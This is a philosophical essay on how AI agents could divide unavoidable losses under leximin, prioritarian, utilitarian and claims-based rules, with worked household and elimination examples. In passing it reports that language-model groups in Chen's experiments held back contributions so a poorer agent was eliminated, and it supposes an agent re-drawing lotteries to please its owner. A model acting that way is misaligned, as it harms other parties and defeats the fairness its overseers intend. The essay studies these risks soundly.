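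Leben's second defence of leximin doesn't depend on what people would choose behind the veil. He holds that morality developed to solve problems of cooperation, and that leximin solves them better than its rivals because it always meets the strong Pareto condition. But the utilitarian and prioritarian principles meet it too. Leben adds that the utilitarian principle recommends uncooperative behaviour in some games. Even so, success in games where everyone can gain is only indirect evidence about how to handle a crash in which someone must lose.

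Another objection is that the algorithm burdens people who take care. Jesse Kirkpatrick argued in Slate in 2016 that a car forced to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet. Leben replies that such dilemmas are so rare that nobody would be safer without a helmet, which seems right. He also denies that this is unfair, saying that the car is not punishing anyone because the algorithm's only purpose is to raise the lowest chance of survival. This is less convincing, because the careful rider bears the loss whatever the purpose. But a utilitarian car would also hit that rider, so the complaint is not specific to leximin.

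Schmidt and Brändle draw on another part of Rawls's work, his idea of public reason. They propose basing rules for self-driving cars on moral beliefs that people with different outlooks share, and using public reason to organise those beliefs. This approach leaves open whether the rules should include maximin.

### Low levels or large losses

Leben made another change in *Ethics for Robots* by applying leximin to how much each person gains or loses, not to their final levels. This makes little difference in a collision, because everyone starts with about the same chance of survival, but it reverses the decision in the shortage. The largest loss to any household is 5 under Plan 1, 8 under Plans 2 and 3, and 26 under Plan 4, so Leben's version picks Plan 1 and ranks Plan 4 last.

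Leben argues that it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the position of others. He imagines six people, one with a health level of 90 and five with a level of 5. One action would bring everyone to 30. The other would raise the healthy person to 99 and the rest to 10. Leximin applied to final levels favours the first action. Leben favours the second, because the first takes 60 units from one person.

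This version protects whoever stands to lose most, who may be the person who already has the most. Agents choosing between A falling from 10 to 5 and C falling from 60 to 54 would let A fall, because C would lose 6 and A only 5. Leben limits this effect by counting only primary goods such as health, opportunity and essential resources. Taking C's luxuries would therefore not count as a loss, since they are wealth beyond what people need.

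Applying leximin to final levels can also give odd results. Suppose a car must hit one of two people. The younger has 30 healthy years left and a 50% chance of surviving if hit, while the older has 5 years left and an 80% chance. Leben uses these figures to show how a car could take life expectancy into account. If the person the car avoids is sure to survive, hitting the younger person leaves the younger with 15 expected years and the older with 5, while hitting the older leaves them with 30 and 4. Leximin applied to those levels favours hitting the younger person, even though this loses 15 expected years to save one. Applied to losses, it favours hitting the older person.

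### One unit against any larger loss

The main objection to leximin is that it lets the smallest loss to the worst-off party outweigh any loss to any number of others. Rawls admitted that it seems extraordinary that a billion-dollar gain to the better-off could be just if the poorest gain a penny but unjust if they lose one. He answered that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, because under just institutions the prospects of different groups tend to rise together.

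That may be true of a society's institutions over decades, but it doesn't help agents who must carry out one of four plans tonight.

Defenders could instead ignore trivial differences in the levels of the worst-off. If the agents treated levels within one unit of each other as equal, Plans 2 and 4 would tie for A and for B, and the agents would choose Plan 2 because it is better for C. But this rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three options leave A and C at (10, 20), (9, 30) and (8, 40). The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because A's level drops by only one unit each time and C's rises. Yet the first beats the third, because A's level is two units higher.

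Sorting levels into fixed bands avoids the circle, but the result depends on where the boundaries fall. If the bands start at zero and are five units wide, 9 and 10 fall into different bands, and the agents choose Plan 4. If the bands are four units wide, 9 and 10 fall into the same band, and the agents choose Plan 2. Some vehicle path-planning software gives up strict priority and uses a weighted combination of maximin and total risk.

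Another way to limit the objection is to ask the worst-off party. Leben's procedure lets people accept a loss if there is time to consult them. The software must check that nobody is forcing them and that they understand what they are agreeing to, with stricter checks for larger losses. Agents managing a shortage often have time for this, unlike a car about to crash.

A might well agree to Plan 2 if C compensated A. If wellbeing is the square root of money, 19 units of money would bring A back from 9 to 10, and C would be willing to pay up to 1,548 to avoid Plan 4. A payment of 19 would leave A at 10, B at 14 and C at 51.8, which is better than Plan 4 under leximin. But leximin agents with the power to order such payments would keep moving money from C to the others until all three households were at about 31.5.

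## Losses that can be shared and losses that fall on one party

Each plan for the shortage fixed how much each household would lose. But agents can often decide how to split a loss, and the principles then give much more similar answers. Sometimes the whole loss has to fall on one party, and most of the principles can then agree on an answer that many people would find repugnant.

The main test case in Chen's benchmark has three agents holding 1, 5 and 6 units of resources. Suppose these numbers are instead the wellbeing of three people, X, Y and Z, who must lose 3 units in total. The agents in charge can divide the loss in any way but cannot move wellbeing from one person to another.

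Leximin agents take 1 unit from Y and 2 from Z, leaving (1, 4, 4). Prioritarian agents do the same for every η above zero. They take the first unit from Z, which brings Z down to Y's level, and then one from each. They would take nothing from X unless the total loss exceeded 9. In the shortage, η mattered because C lost more than A gained when A was spared. Here every division leaves a total of 9, so protecting X does not increase the total loss.

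For the same reason, utilitarian agents are indifferent between (1, 4, 4) and (0, 3, 6). If the numbers were resources that do more good for people who have less, these agents would choose (1, 4, 4) too, just as Edgeworth's tax falls on the richest first.

The exception is the principle of maximizing the number of people who have enough. With a threshold of 5, the distribution (1, 4, 4) leaves nobody with enough, so agents following this principle would instead take all 3 units from either Y or Z.

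### Dividing a loss by claims

Another family of rules is based on what people are owed instead of how well off they end up. Economists developed these rules for bankruptcy, where creditors have claims on an estate that is too small to pay them all. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) sets out the standard ones. Suppose X, Y and Z have claims of 1, 5 and 6 on a supply that has shrunk from 12 units to 9.

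| Rule | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards, up to each claim | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional to claims | 0.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Aumann–Maschler | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Equal losses, up to each claim | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published their rule in 1985 to explain a puzzling case in the Talmud about the estate of a man with three wives. It extends another Talmudic ruling, in which two people who claim the same garment split only the disputed part equally. In the example, X and Y get 4.25 units between them. X claims only 1 of these, so the other 3.25 go to Y. They split the disputed unit equally, which leaves X with 0.5 and Y with 3.75. The same reasoning gives the right shares for X and Z, and for Y and Z.

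If the numbers measured wellbeing, leximin and prioritarian agents would rank the four rules in the order of the table, because equal awards gives the division they would choose. Utilitarian agents would be indifferent among the rules.

Broome held that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 seems fair, and Broome's formula does not depend on which of them is poorer. But paying them 5 and 15 would satisfy the formula equally well, because it concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add a requirement to satisfy claims as far as possible, and give it priority. This rules out wasting part of the supply, much as the Pareto condition does.

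They also separate the amount of a claim from its strength. Anna works one day a week on a joint project and Beta works three, and the result is worth 20. Each has a claim on the whole 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna's fair share is 5. This distinction would suit agents that share a resource their owners funded unequally.

Whether agents should use claims or wellbeing depends on what the numbers represent. If X, Y and Z had prepaid for 1, 5 and 6 hours of computing time, a proportional cut would be easy to defend. If the numbers are levels of wellbeing, it is hard to see why being better off would give Z a claim to stay that way.

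Claims rules can also reward exaggeration, since a larger claim never brings a smaller award and may bring a bigger one. Zumer and colleagues ask when the cost of supporting a claim can prevent this. Under the proportional rule, people claim exactly what they are due only if proving a true claim is free and each unit falsely claimed costs at least one unit. Under the Aumann–Maschler rule, two claimants will claim honestly whenever supporting a true claim costs at most half a unit per unit claimed and supporting a false one costs at least half. No other rule in a very broad class works for a wider range of costs. For three claimants, the best rule is a variant that, in this example, would guarantee each of them a third of their claim instead of half, leaving X with only 0.33.

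Agents that apply leximin to self-reported wellbeing have the opposite problem, because people gain by appearing worse off. If Z reported 3 instead of 6, the agents would take 2.5 units from Y and only 0.5 from Z.

### When exactly one must go

Now suppose the loss is indivisible, and the agents must eliminate exactly one of the three. In Chen's model, survival matters more to each agent than any amount of resources. We can represent this by adding 100 to each survivor's level of 1, 5 or 6 and giving the eliminated agent 0.

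| Who goes | X | Y | Z | Total | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 105 | 106 | 211 | 0, 105, 106 |
| Y | 101 | 0 | 106 | 207 | 0, 101, 106 |
| Z | 101 | 105 | 0 | 206 | 0, 101, 105 |

Utilitarian agents remove X, the poorest, because this leaves the highest total. Leximin agents do the same. The lowest level is 0 whoever is removed, so they compare the next lowest, which is 105 if X is removed and 101 otherwise. Prioritarian agents also remove X, because the victim's 0 counts the same whoever it is, and the survivors are best off when X is not among them. (If η is 1 or more, the formula works only if the victim ends slightly above zero.) Agents that consider only the number of survivors are indifferent, because two people survive in every case.

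Anonymity and the strong Pareto condition together imply this result. Removing Z gives (101, 105, 0), which by anonymity is as good as (0, 105, 101). Removing X gives (0, 105, 106), which is better than (0, 105, 101) for one person and worse for nobody. So removing X is better than removing Z, and by the same argument it is better than removing Y. Suppes's test, which combines the two conditions, ruled out none of the four household plans, but here it rules out everything except removing the poorest person. Raising η or setting the value of survival at a million would not change this result.

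Leximin and prioritarian agents normally protect X because a loss would leave X lower than it would leave anyone else. That reason doesn't apply to elimination, which would leave any of the parties at the same level, so the agents can only choose by comparing the survivors' levels. An indivisible loss doesn't have this effect unless it eliminates someone. If one person had to lose exactly 1 unit from the original levels of 1, 5 and 6, leximin and prioritarian agents would take it from Z.

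Measuring wellbeing over whole lives can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the lives of X, Y and Z have so far been worth 10, 50 and 60, and survival would add 100 to each. Listed from lowest to highest, removing X gives lifetime totals of 10, 150 and 160, and removing Z gives 60, 110 and 150. Leximin and prioritarian agents now remove Z, and utilitarian agents are indifferent. This will appeal to people who think someone who has already had a good life has less to complain about, but it still singles out one person who is certain to be removed.

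### Drawing lots

In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem, Diamond compared giving an indivisible good to one of two people with tossing a coin for it. If it would be equally good for either person to get it, the two options have the same value in expected utility theory, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

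The conflict is sharper for X, because removing X ranks above the alternatives under the principles. If a lottery gives each person a 1 in 3 chance of removal, their expected outcomes are two thirds of 101, 105 and 106.

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected levels if X goes | 0 | 105 | 106 | 211 |
| Expected levels under the equal lottery | 67.3 | 70 | 70.7 | 208 |

The choice depends on whether the agents apply the principle ex post or ex ante. Ex post, they score each possible outcome and average the scores. With an η of 0.5, the sum of the square roots is 20.54 if they remove X and averages 20.39 under the lottery, so they remove X. Ex ante, they apply the same formula to the expected levels. The lottery then scores 24.98, against 20.54 for removing X, so they choose the lottery. Leximin agents also switch from removing X to the lottery, because the lowest expected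 level is 67.3 with the lottery and 0 without it. Utilitarian agents remove X in both cases, because the total is 211 if they do and averages 208 under the lottery.

The ex ante principles can favour slightly unequal chances. If η is 0.5, the best lottery removes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%. If η is 1, the three probabilities are equal, and under leximin they are 31%, 34% and 35%.

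A familiar objection is that ex ante equality seems to require drawing lots forever. Once the draw has picked X, X's prospects are 0 again, and a new lottery would restore equality. *Assessing risky social situations* reports a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal (1992), who let the decision depend on the past and calculate expectations only at the relevant time. X has already had a fair chance, so nobody needs to draw again. Software can follow this rule only if it keeps a record of the draw. An agent that restarted without one could keep drawing until it got a result its owner liked.

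A more serious objection is that a choice can give everyone good prospects and still leave someone with a terrible outcome. Suppose the agents could also avoid removing anyone by slowing all three down, which would leave each at 65 for certain. The lottery gives everyone a higher expected level, so ex ante Pareto requires it, although one person will certainly end at 0. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject ex ante Pareto because of choices like this. As their title suggests, the agents should choose as they would if they knew the result of the draw. Prioritarian agents would prefer 65 for everyone whoever the victim turned out to be, so they can choose it without knowing who that is. This is a good argument for sharing a loss whenever that is possible. It doesn't show that lotteries are pointless when sharing is impossible, because someone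 then ends at 0 with or without a lottery.

### What fairness adds

Broome's theory explains why the lottery might be fair. When people have equal claims to something indivisible, the agents cannot satisfy the claims equally, but they can give everyone an equal chance. However, *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is perfectly achieved even if every candidate gets nothing. By that standard, removing all three people would be terrible but perfectly fair, so fairness can only be one consideration among several.

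In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing because the greater good overrides fairness. Removing X without a draw also does more good, but the gain is only 3 units of expected wellbeing. It is hard to believe that this justifies taking away X's two-thirds chance of survival.

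In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek was inclined to flip a coin even when one option would save more people. Ben Bradley describes the principle Taurek seems to use as giving each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. Lang and Lawlor argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (2016) that Taurek's position was weaker than this. The principle is hard to accept when the numbers differ, since it would leave five people to die half the time to give one person an equal chance. But two people survive whichever of X, Y and Z goes, so even someone who would always save the greater number can favour the lottery here.

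Views based on individual complaints, such as Scanlon's, imply different choices depending on whether complaints are assessed before or after the loss. After the loss, the victim can complain of losing 101 units if it is X, 105 if it is Y or 106 if it is Z. Agents that minimise the largest complaint would therefore remove X. Before the loss, X can complain that being removed for certain takes away the expected level of 67.3 that a lottery would give X. Y and Z can complain that a lottery lowers their expected levels by 35 and 35.3. X's complaint is nearly twice as strong as either of these, so the agents should draw lots.

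X might also object to being chosen for having the least. Anonymity permits the rule "remove whoever is poorest" because the rule doesn't name anyone. Chen's definition of exploitation comes closer to capturing X's objection, since it covers eliminating an agent chosen by its rank when the survivors had enough resources to meet the group's target. In the main test case, the target is 10 and the two richer agents hold 11, so eliminating the poorest is exploitation. But if one agent must be eliminated, choosing X is not exploitation under this definition.

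Always removing the poorest party would violate a right not to be targeted, and so would always removing the richest, Z. Part of the case for such a right is that people change their behavior when they know the rule. If X, Y and Z contributed 10 of their combined 12 units and all survived, their total wellbeing would be 302. If Y and Z held back until X was removed and then contributed the 10 themselves, it would be 201. A rule of removing the poorest gives Y and Z a reason to hold back, and groups of language models in Chen's experiments often did so. The rule can therefore do great harm even though following it gives the best outcome each time someone has to be removed.

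This argument does not apply when nobody could have prevented the loss. The right then rests on the belief that having less should not be a reason to lose everything. Many people share that belief, but no ranking of outcomes by final wellbeing can reflect it without giving up anonymity or the strong Pareto condition.

### Proportional fairness for harmful decisions

Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, develop a theory of fairness for public decisions that impose losses, such as a utility's choice of which neighbourhoods to cut off during a shortage. Each option carries a loss for each person, and the decision-maker chooses a lottery over the options.

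Two of the conditions they examine settle the case of X, Y and Z. Weak symmetry requires equal chances when there is one option per person and each option gives that person a loss of 1 and everyone else no loss. Scale-freeness means that multiplying all of one person's losses by a constant doesn't change the decision. X would lose 101 from removal, Y 105 and Z 106. Rescaling makes each loss 1, so each person must face a 1 in 3 chance of bearing the loss. Unlike the other principles, this argument doesn't require comparing one person's wellbeing with another's.

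Proportional fairness itself is less decisive, because both the equal lottery and removing X for certain satisfy it. A lottery is proportionally fair if, for every option, each person's loss under that option divided by their expected loss under the lottery averages at least 1 across people. Removing X for certain passes because Y and Z then have an expected loss of zero, which makes the ratio infinite for any option that harms either of them. To exclude such results, Cookson and colleagues also consider requiring that everyone bear some expected loss.

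A more direct safeguard is called individual fair share. For X, Y and Z, it limits each person's chance of removal to two thirds, and a strong version limits it to one third. Removing X for certain violates both versions. The strong version is not always achievable, because if the agents could spare only one of the three, somebody would face at least a two-thirds chance of harm.

Proportional fairness can give strange results when a decision affects groups of different sizes. Suppose the agents must cut off either a street of 99 homes or a single house, and each household would lose the same amount. The only proportionally fair lottery in which everyone bears some expected cost cuts off the street with a probability of 99%. Adding homes to the street would make it more likely to be cut off, which is the opposite of what anyone trying to limit the number of households harmed would want.

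Cookson and colleagues propose another rule that avoids this. For each person, it measures how much better each option is than their worst one, then chooses the lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected improvements. The street then faces only a 1% chance of losing power, and X, Y and Z still have equal chances. But the rule sometimes fails to guarantee the strong fair share even when that share is achievable. Whether any natural rule works well in both kinds of case is still open.

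Scale-freeness also creates a problem when people have different amounts at stake. Given the four household plans, an agent following the rule would carry out Plan 3 with a probability of about 54% and Plan 2 otherwise. B loses 2 units under every plan except Plan 3, and under the rule, sparing B those 2 units counts as much as sparing A its worst loss of 8 or C its worst loss of 26. The agent would therefore let A fall to 2 more often than not.

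## Applying one principle through many separate decisions

Operators often split a job between several agents, each of which applies the principle to its own part. The combined result can be bad even if every agent follows the principle perfectly.

Suppose households A and B both start at a wellbeing of 10. One agent manages heating and must take either 5 units from A or 4 from each household. Another manages hot water and must take either 5 from B or 4 from each. If both agents follow leximin, the heating agent compares (5, 10) with (6, 6) and spreads the loss, because that leaves the worse-off household at 6 instead of 5. The hot-water agent reasons the same way, so each household loses 4 twice and ends at 2.

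| | Hot water: 5 from B | Hot water: 4 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Heating: 5 from A | (5, 5) | (1, 6) |
| Heating: 4 from each | (6, 1) | (2, 2) |

Leximin ranks (5, 5) highest of the four results, so the agents have failed by their own standard.

Showing both agents the whole table may not help. If the heating agent expects the other to spread its loss, it should spread its own, since (2, 2) is better than (1, 6). If it expects the other to take 5 from B, it should take 5 from A. Two agents with the same goal can therefore get stuck at (2, 2).

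Acting in turn helps only if the first agent looks ahead. Once the heating agent has spread its loss, the hot-water agent compares (6, 1) with (2, 2) and spreads its loss too. If the heating agent takes 5 from A instead, the hot-water agent takes 5 from B. A heating agent that foresees this will take 5 from A, although that choice violates leximin when considered alone.

### How strong the priority has to be

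Utilitarian agents avoid the trap because one loss of 5 is smaller than two losses of 4. Agents that give moderate priority to the worse off avoid it too. With an η of 0.5, they compare the sums of the square roots, which are 5.40 for (5, 10) and 4.90 for (6, 6), so each agent takes 5 from one household. Prioritarian agents spread the loss only when η is above about 4.3, and then they also end at (2, 2).

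Moderate priority can still fail when spreading the loss is less wasteful. Suppose each household loses some amount other than 4 when an agent spreads the loss. If that amount is above 2.5, both households do better when each agent takes 5 from a different household. But agents that judge their decisions separately will spread the loss when the amount falls in the following ranges.

| Principle | Cost to each household at which agents fall into the trap |
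|---|---|
| Utilitarian | None |
| Prioritarian, η = 0.5 | 2.5 to 2.71 |
| Prioritarian, η = 1 | 2.5 to 2.93 |
| Prioritarian, η = 2 | 2.5 to 3.33 |
| Leximin | 2.5 to 5 |

Agents that minimise the total shortfall below a threshold fall into the original trap if the threshold is between 5 and 7. Leben's version of leximin, which compares losses instead of final levels, also fails, because under that rule a largest loss of 4 is better than one of 5.

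The utilitarian principle works well here because a unit of loss counts the same whatever else happens to the household. Under the prioritarian principle and leximin, the importance of a loss depends on how well off the household ends up, which depends on the other agents' decisions.

Even utilitarian agents can be sure of minimizing the total loss through separate decisions only if losses of wellbeing add up across those decisions, which they may not do when agents take money. Suppose A has 100 units of money, B has 256, and wellbeing is the square root of money. Two agents must each take 50 from A or 90 from B. Either agent acting alone would reduce A's wellbeing by 2.9 or B's by 3.1, so both take from A. But the second 50 is all A has left, so the total loss of wellbeing is 10. If one agent had taken from A and the other from B, the total loss would have been only 6.0.

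### Franke's argument and the replies to it

*Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (Franke 2024) argues that satisfying Rawls's difference principle in each separate situation does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. This is a problem for engineers who build maximin into one algorithm at a time and hope to make society more just by Rawls's standard. Some other standards are met overall whenever they are met in each decision. For example, if every agent takes equal amounts from A and B, then A and B have equal total losses.

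The result depends partly on how one reads Rawls. In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out that people usually interpret the difference principle as leximin, but that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off individuals. If A and B both belong to that group, the agents compare an average of 7.5 with one of 6, and each takes 5 from one household. The trap returns if A and B stand for two different groups.

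The period the principle covers also matters. *The difference principle and time* argues that Rawls's principle is indeterminate because it does not mention time explicitly. Suppose the two agents act a year apart and the households recover in between. In each year, spreading the loss leaves the worse-off household at 6 instead of 5. Over both years, however, spreading gives each household a total of 12 instead of 15. Someone who cares about how people fare each year could therefore defend the agents' choice.

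One reply to Franke is that designers can use maximin in an algorithm without claiming to implement Rawls's theory. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) distinguishes the two terms, treating the difference principle as maximin applied in a particular context and under specific conditions. This answers the charge of misreading Rawls, but the two households still end at 2.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) accepts that the difference principle is not meant to govern every algorithmic decision, but adds that companies are part of society and should share its concern for the worst-off. That is reasonable, though that concern is what led both agents to spread their losses. A company also has to consider what other companies' systems are doing to the same people.

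A response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), suggests looking to broader policies such as taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income. In a shortage, this could mean letting agents minimise the total loss and using the tax system to compensate the poorest households. This arrangement makes sense if the compensation arrives and money can make up for the loss, but it would not help someone whose oxygen machine had stopped.

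Case-by-case maximin can also work well in practice. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* describes a harvesting simulation in which agents used maximin in their own decisions. The norms that emerged left the worst-off agent better off than the norms in societies of agents without the rule. This is compatible with Franke's argument, which is only that such success isn't guaranteed.

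The difficulty extends beyond Rawls. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) shows that two distributions that are fair separately can be unfair together, and that the unfairness of two others can cancel out. It concludes that every non-trivial theory of fairness has this problem. *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) replies that theories based on cooperative game theory can avoid it.

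The best-known rule from that field is the Shapley value. It charges each party the amount that party would add to the total cost if the parties joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the costs of separate jobs add up, each party's charges do too, so splitting the work between agents does not change what anyone owes. But the charges depend only on the costs that parties cause. Like the utilitarian principle, the rule avoids conflicts between separate and combined decisions by ignoring how badly off the parties are.

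### Judging risks one at a time or all together

Separate decisions raise a similar question about risk, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An AI agent that lacks moral responsibility of its own acts as a proxy for people, but it is often unclear for whom. It could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the driver of a car, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of such decisions at once.

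Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident would save 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that choice seems neither irrational nor immoral.

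Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices in advance, and their outcomes are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing it now looks unreasonably cautious.

In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, always staying in the lane would kill about 300 people, compared with about 200 for always changing lanes.

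Both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. Agents that adopt their users' caution will almost certainly cause more deaths overall. Agents that follow the designer's view will make choices that their users would reject even after careful thought, and will shift control from individuals to companies and governments. Thoma also thinks it unfair to hold users or designers responsible for choices that make sense only from the other's position. Designers can't avoid the problem by saying that an agent acts for everyone, because they still have to decide which set of choices to evaluate.

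The case for the designer's view depends on how favourable the gamble is. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral centre would still gamble if the chance of saving three people were only 34%. But over a hundred rescues, gambling at those odds would have close to an even chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. The centre would need about 27,000 rescues to be 99% sure of saving more people by gambling.

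Whether the outcomes are independent matters just as much. If one software fault could make all hundred gambles fail together, the designer would face a coin toss between 300 lives and none. Copies of one model may well share faults, so making many decisions does not always spread the risk.

Taking the designer's view does not require adopting the utilitarian principle either. The fixed tariff leaves household B at 16, and the variable one leaves it at 8 or 25 with equal probability. If 10,000 such households all took the variable tariff, their average would be very close to 16.5, but about 5,000 of them would be at 8. A prioritarian designer with an η of 0.5 would still prefer the fixed tariff for all of them. Large numbers make the overall result predictable, but one household's gain makes up for another's loss only under a principle that allows it.

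### What agents must know

Unlike utilitarian agents, agents that follow the other principles need to know not only how much each party would lose but also how well off each party is, which changes as other agents act.

Suppose ten agents must each take either 1 unit from household A, which is at 10, or 1.1 units from household B, which is at 16. Utilitarian agents all take from A, leaving it at 0. Prioritarian agents with an η of 0.5 that know only the starting levels all take from B, leaving it at 5, half of A's level. If these prioritarian agents instead act in turn and check a shared record of current levels, seven take from B and three from A, leaving B at 8.3 and A at 7.

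These levels are never exact. Parfit (1997) warned in *Equality and Priority* that figures for wellbeing "misleadingly suggest precision" and doubted that precise differences existed even in principle. Some principles are less sensitive to this imprecision than others. In the heating example, a leximin agent that overestimated A's level by one unit would take 5 from A instead of spreading the loss. An agent with an η of 0.5 would not change its choice until it underestimated A's level by almost 5 units.

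Prioritarian agents, like leximin ones, give parties a reason to understate what they have. When η is 1, losing a tenth of one's wellbeing counts the same at every level. To stop A falling from 10 to 9, prioritarian agents would take up to 6 units from C, whose wellbeing is 60. If C convinced them that its wellbeing was 12, they would take at most 1.2. Agents acting for households could learn to conceal resources for the same reason, much as groups of language models held back their contributions in Chen's experiments.

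Dividing the work among several agents makes lies harder to catch, because a household can tell each agent a different story. A shared record would reveal the inconsistencies, but if a household got a lie into the record, every agent would rely on it.

Under the utilitarian principle, people have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and economists have a remedy. Suppose the agents must disconnect A or B, and A reports a loss of 3 while B reports 2. They disconnect B and charge A the 2 that B reported. If A's true loss were only 1, exaggerating would have meant paying 2 to avoid a loss of 1.

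This works only for parties that can afford the charge. It also doesn't extend to leximin in general. The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, with three or more options and no limits on the parties' possible losses, payments can make honesty each party's best strategy only under rules that maximise a weighted total.

### Which parties an agent can ignore

An agent whose principle is separable can ignore anyone who fares the same under the options it is comparing, so it does not always need to know how well off everyone is. The prioritarian principle, the utilitarian principle, leximin and both main versions of the sufficientarian principle are all separable.

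Maximin is not separable. If a third household is at 1 whatever the heating agent does, maximin ranks (5, 10, 1) and (6, 6, 1) equally, while leximin still ranks the second higher. Buchak's rank-weighted rule is not separable either.

Separability did not help the two leximin agents, because both affected A and B, but it does help when no household depends on more than one agent. Suppose one agent makes every decision that affects A and B, another makes every decision that affects C and D, and neither changes the other's options. If both follow the same separable principle, a better result for A and B is an improvement overall, whatever happens to C and D, and the same holds for a better result for C and D. The two agents can then choose independently and still reach the best overall result.

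Operators should therefore divide the work by household instead of by appliance where they can. One agent would manage heating and hot water for both A and B, and would see that taking 5 from each is better than taking 8.

If all four households draw on the same power supply, however, giving more to one pair leaves less for the other, so somebody still has to decide how to divide the supply between the agents.

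### Learning each agent's share of a common limit

One solution is to apply the principle to the rules all the agents follow instead of to each decision. *Transparency as design publicity* draws a similar lesson from Rawls, who justified institutions by the outcomes they tend to produce. The paper proposes judging an algorithm by how well its performance meets its design goals.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, where one must wait. One is carrying an urgent package, and the other is on its way to collect something. A rule against collisions does not determine which should give way, and if both robots face the same penalty for a collision, both may stop.

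Their method, LiRA, applies to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Engineers often enforce a common limit by subtracting a penalty from every agent's reward, and raising the penalty while the group is over the limit. LiRA also learns how to divide that penalty. Each agent subtracts

number of agents × penalty rate × the agent's share × the group's cost

The shares add up to 1, so equal shares give every agent the ordinary penalty. In a group of three, an agent with a share of 0.395 would face about 1.2 times that penalty and have more reason to change its behaviour.

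LiRA sets the shares by pausing training and running several trial continuations from the same point. It measures each trial's total reward, estimates which change in the shares would raise this total, and makes a small adjustment. It then discards the trials and resumes training. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, changing the shares can alter total welfare while the group's cost stays exactly at its limit. The neural networks in their experiments do not meet those conditions.

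In one experiment, three simulated buildings shared a cap on the electricity they drew from the grid. The total comfort score rose from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510 with learned ones, and the average excess over the cap stayed just within its budget. In one run the researchers examined closely, two buildings had been too cold from overusing their cooling. LiRA gave them shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and they used less electricity and became more comfortable. The third building, which tended to be too warm, got a share of 0.218 and lost almost nothing.

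The evidence for an improvement is modest. The averages come from three training runs, and results varied between runs by more than the gain. When Cao and colleagues changed one setting of the method at a time, three of the six alternatives scored worse than equal shares. The experiment is also an ethically easy case, because the buildings with the largest shares of the penalty benefited from using less power.

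The corridor is harder because one robot has to lose time. LiRA follows the utilitarian principle by maximising the sum of the agents' rewards, so it puts the burden on whichever robot loses least by waiting. The learned shares are the same in every situation, so that robot would keep facing the larger penalty however often it had already waited.

The method allows fixed weights that favour particular agents, but an agent's weight does not increase as it becomes worse off. A prioritarian version would replace the sum of rewards with a sum of adjusted rewards. The exponential formula would work for the buildings, but the square-root formula would not, because their scores are negative. Letting the shares depend on the situation could also spread the waiting more evenly, although Cao and colleagues point out that this would make the learning problem harder.

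## How single language models allocate losses and benefits

The agents in the household examples follow a principle because somebody told them to. A language model without such an instruction still has to choose an allocation, and researchers can try to infer from its choices which principle, if any, it follows. Most studies concern benefits such as goods and opportunities, and only a few examine situations resembling unavoidable losses.

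### Scoring choices against a principle

The simplest method is to count how often each principle predicts a model's choice. If a model picked Plan 1 in 70 of 100 trials, the utilitarian principle would have predicted 70% of its choices. The count helps tell principles apart only in cases where they predict different choices. In Edgeworth's tax example, the utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin principles all require taking the money from household C, so a model that does so could be following any of them.

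A finer method estimates η, the priority parameter. Suppose a model must either let A fall from 9 to 5 or take something from C, which is at 60. The most the model would take from C to prevent A's loss indicates how much priority it gives A.

| Most the model would take from C | Matching principle |
|---|---|
| 4 | Utilitarian |
| 11.3 | Prioritarian, η = 0.5 |
| 26.7 | Prioritarian, η = 1 |
| 49 | Least total shortfall below 15 |
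| 50.5 | Prioritarian, η = 2 |
| Just under 55 | Leximin |

The shortfall rule and an η of 2 give almost the same answer to this question. Asking it again with A above 15 would distinguish them, because the shortfall rule would then give A no priority.

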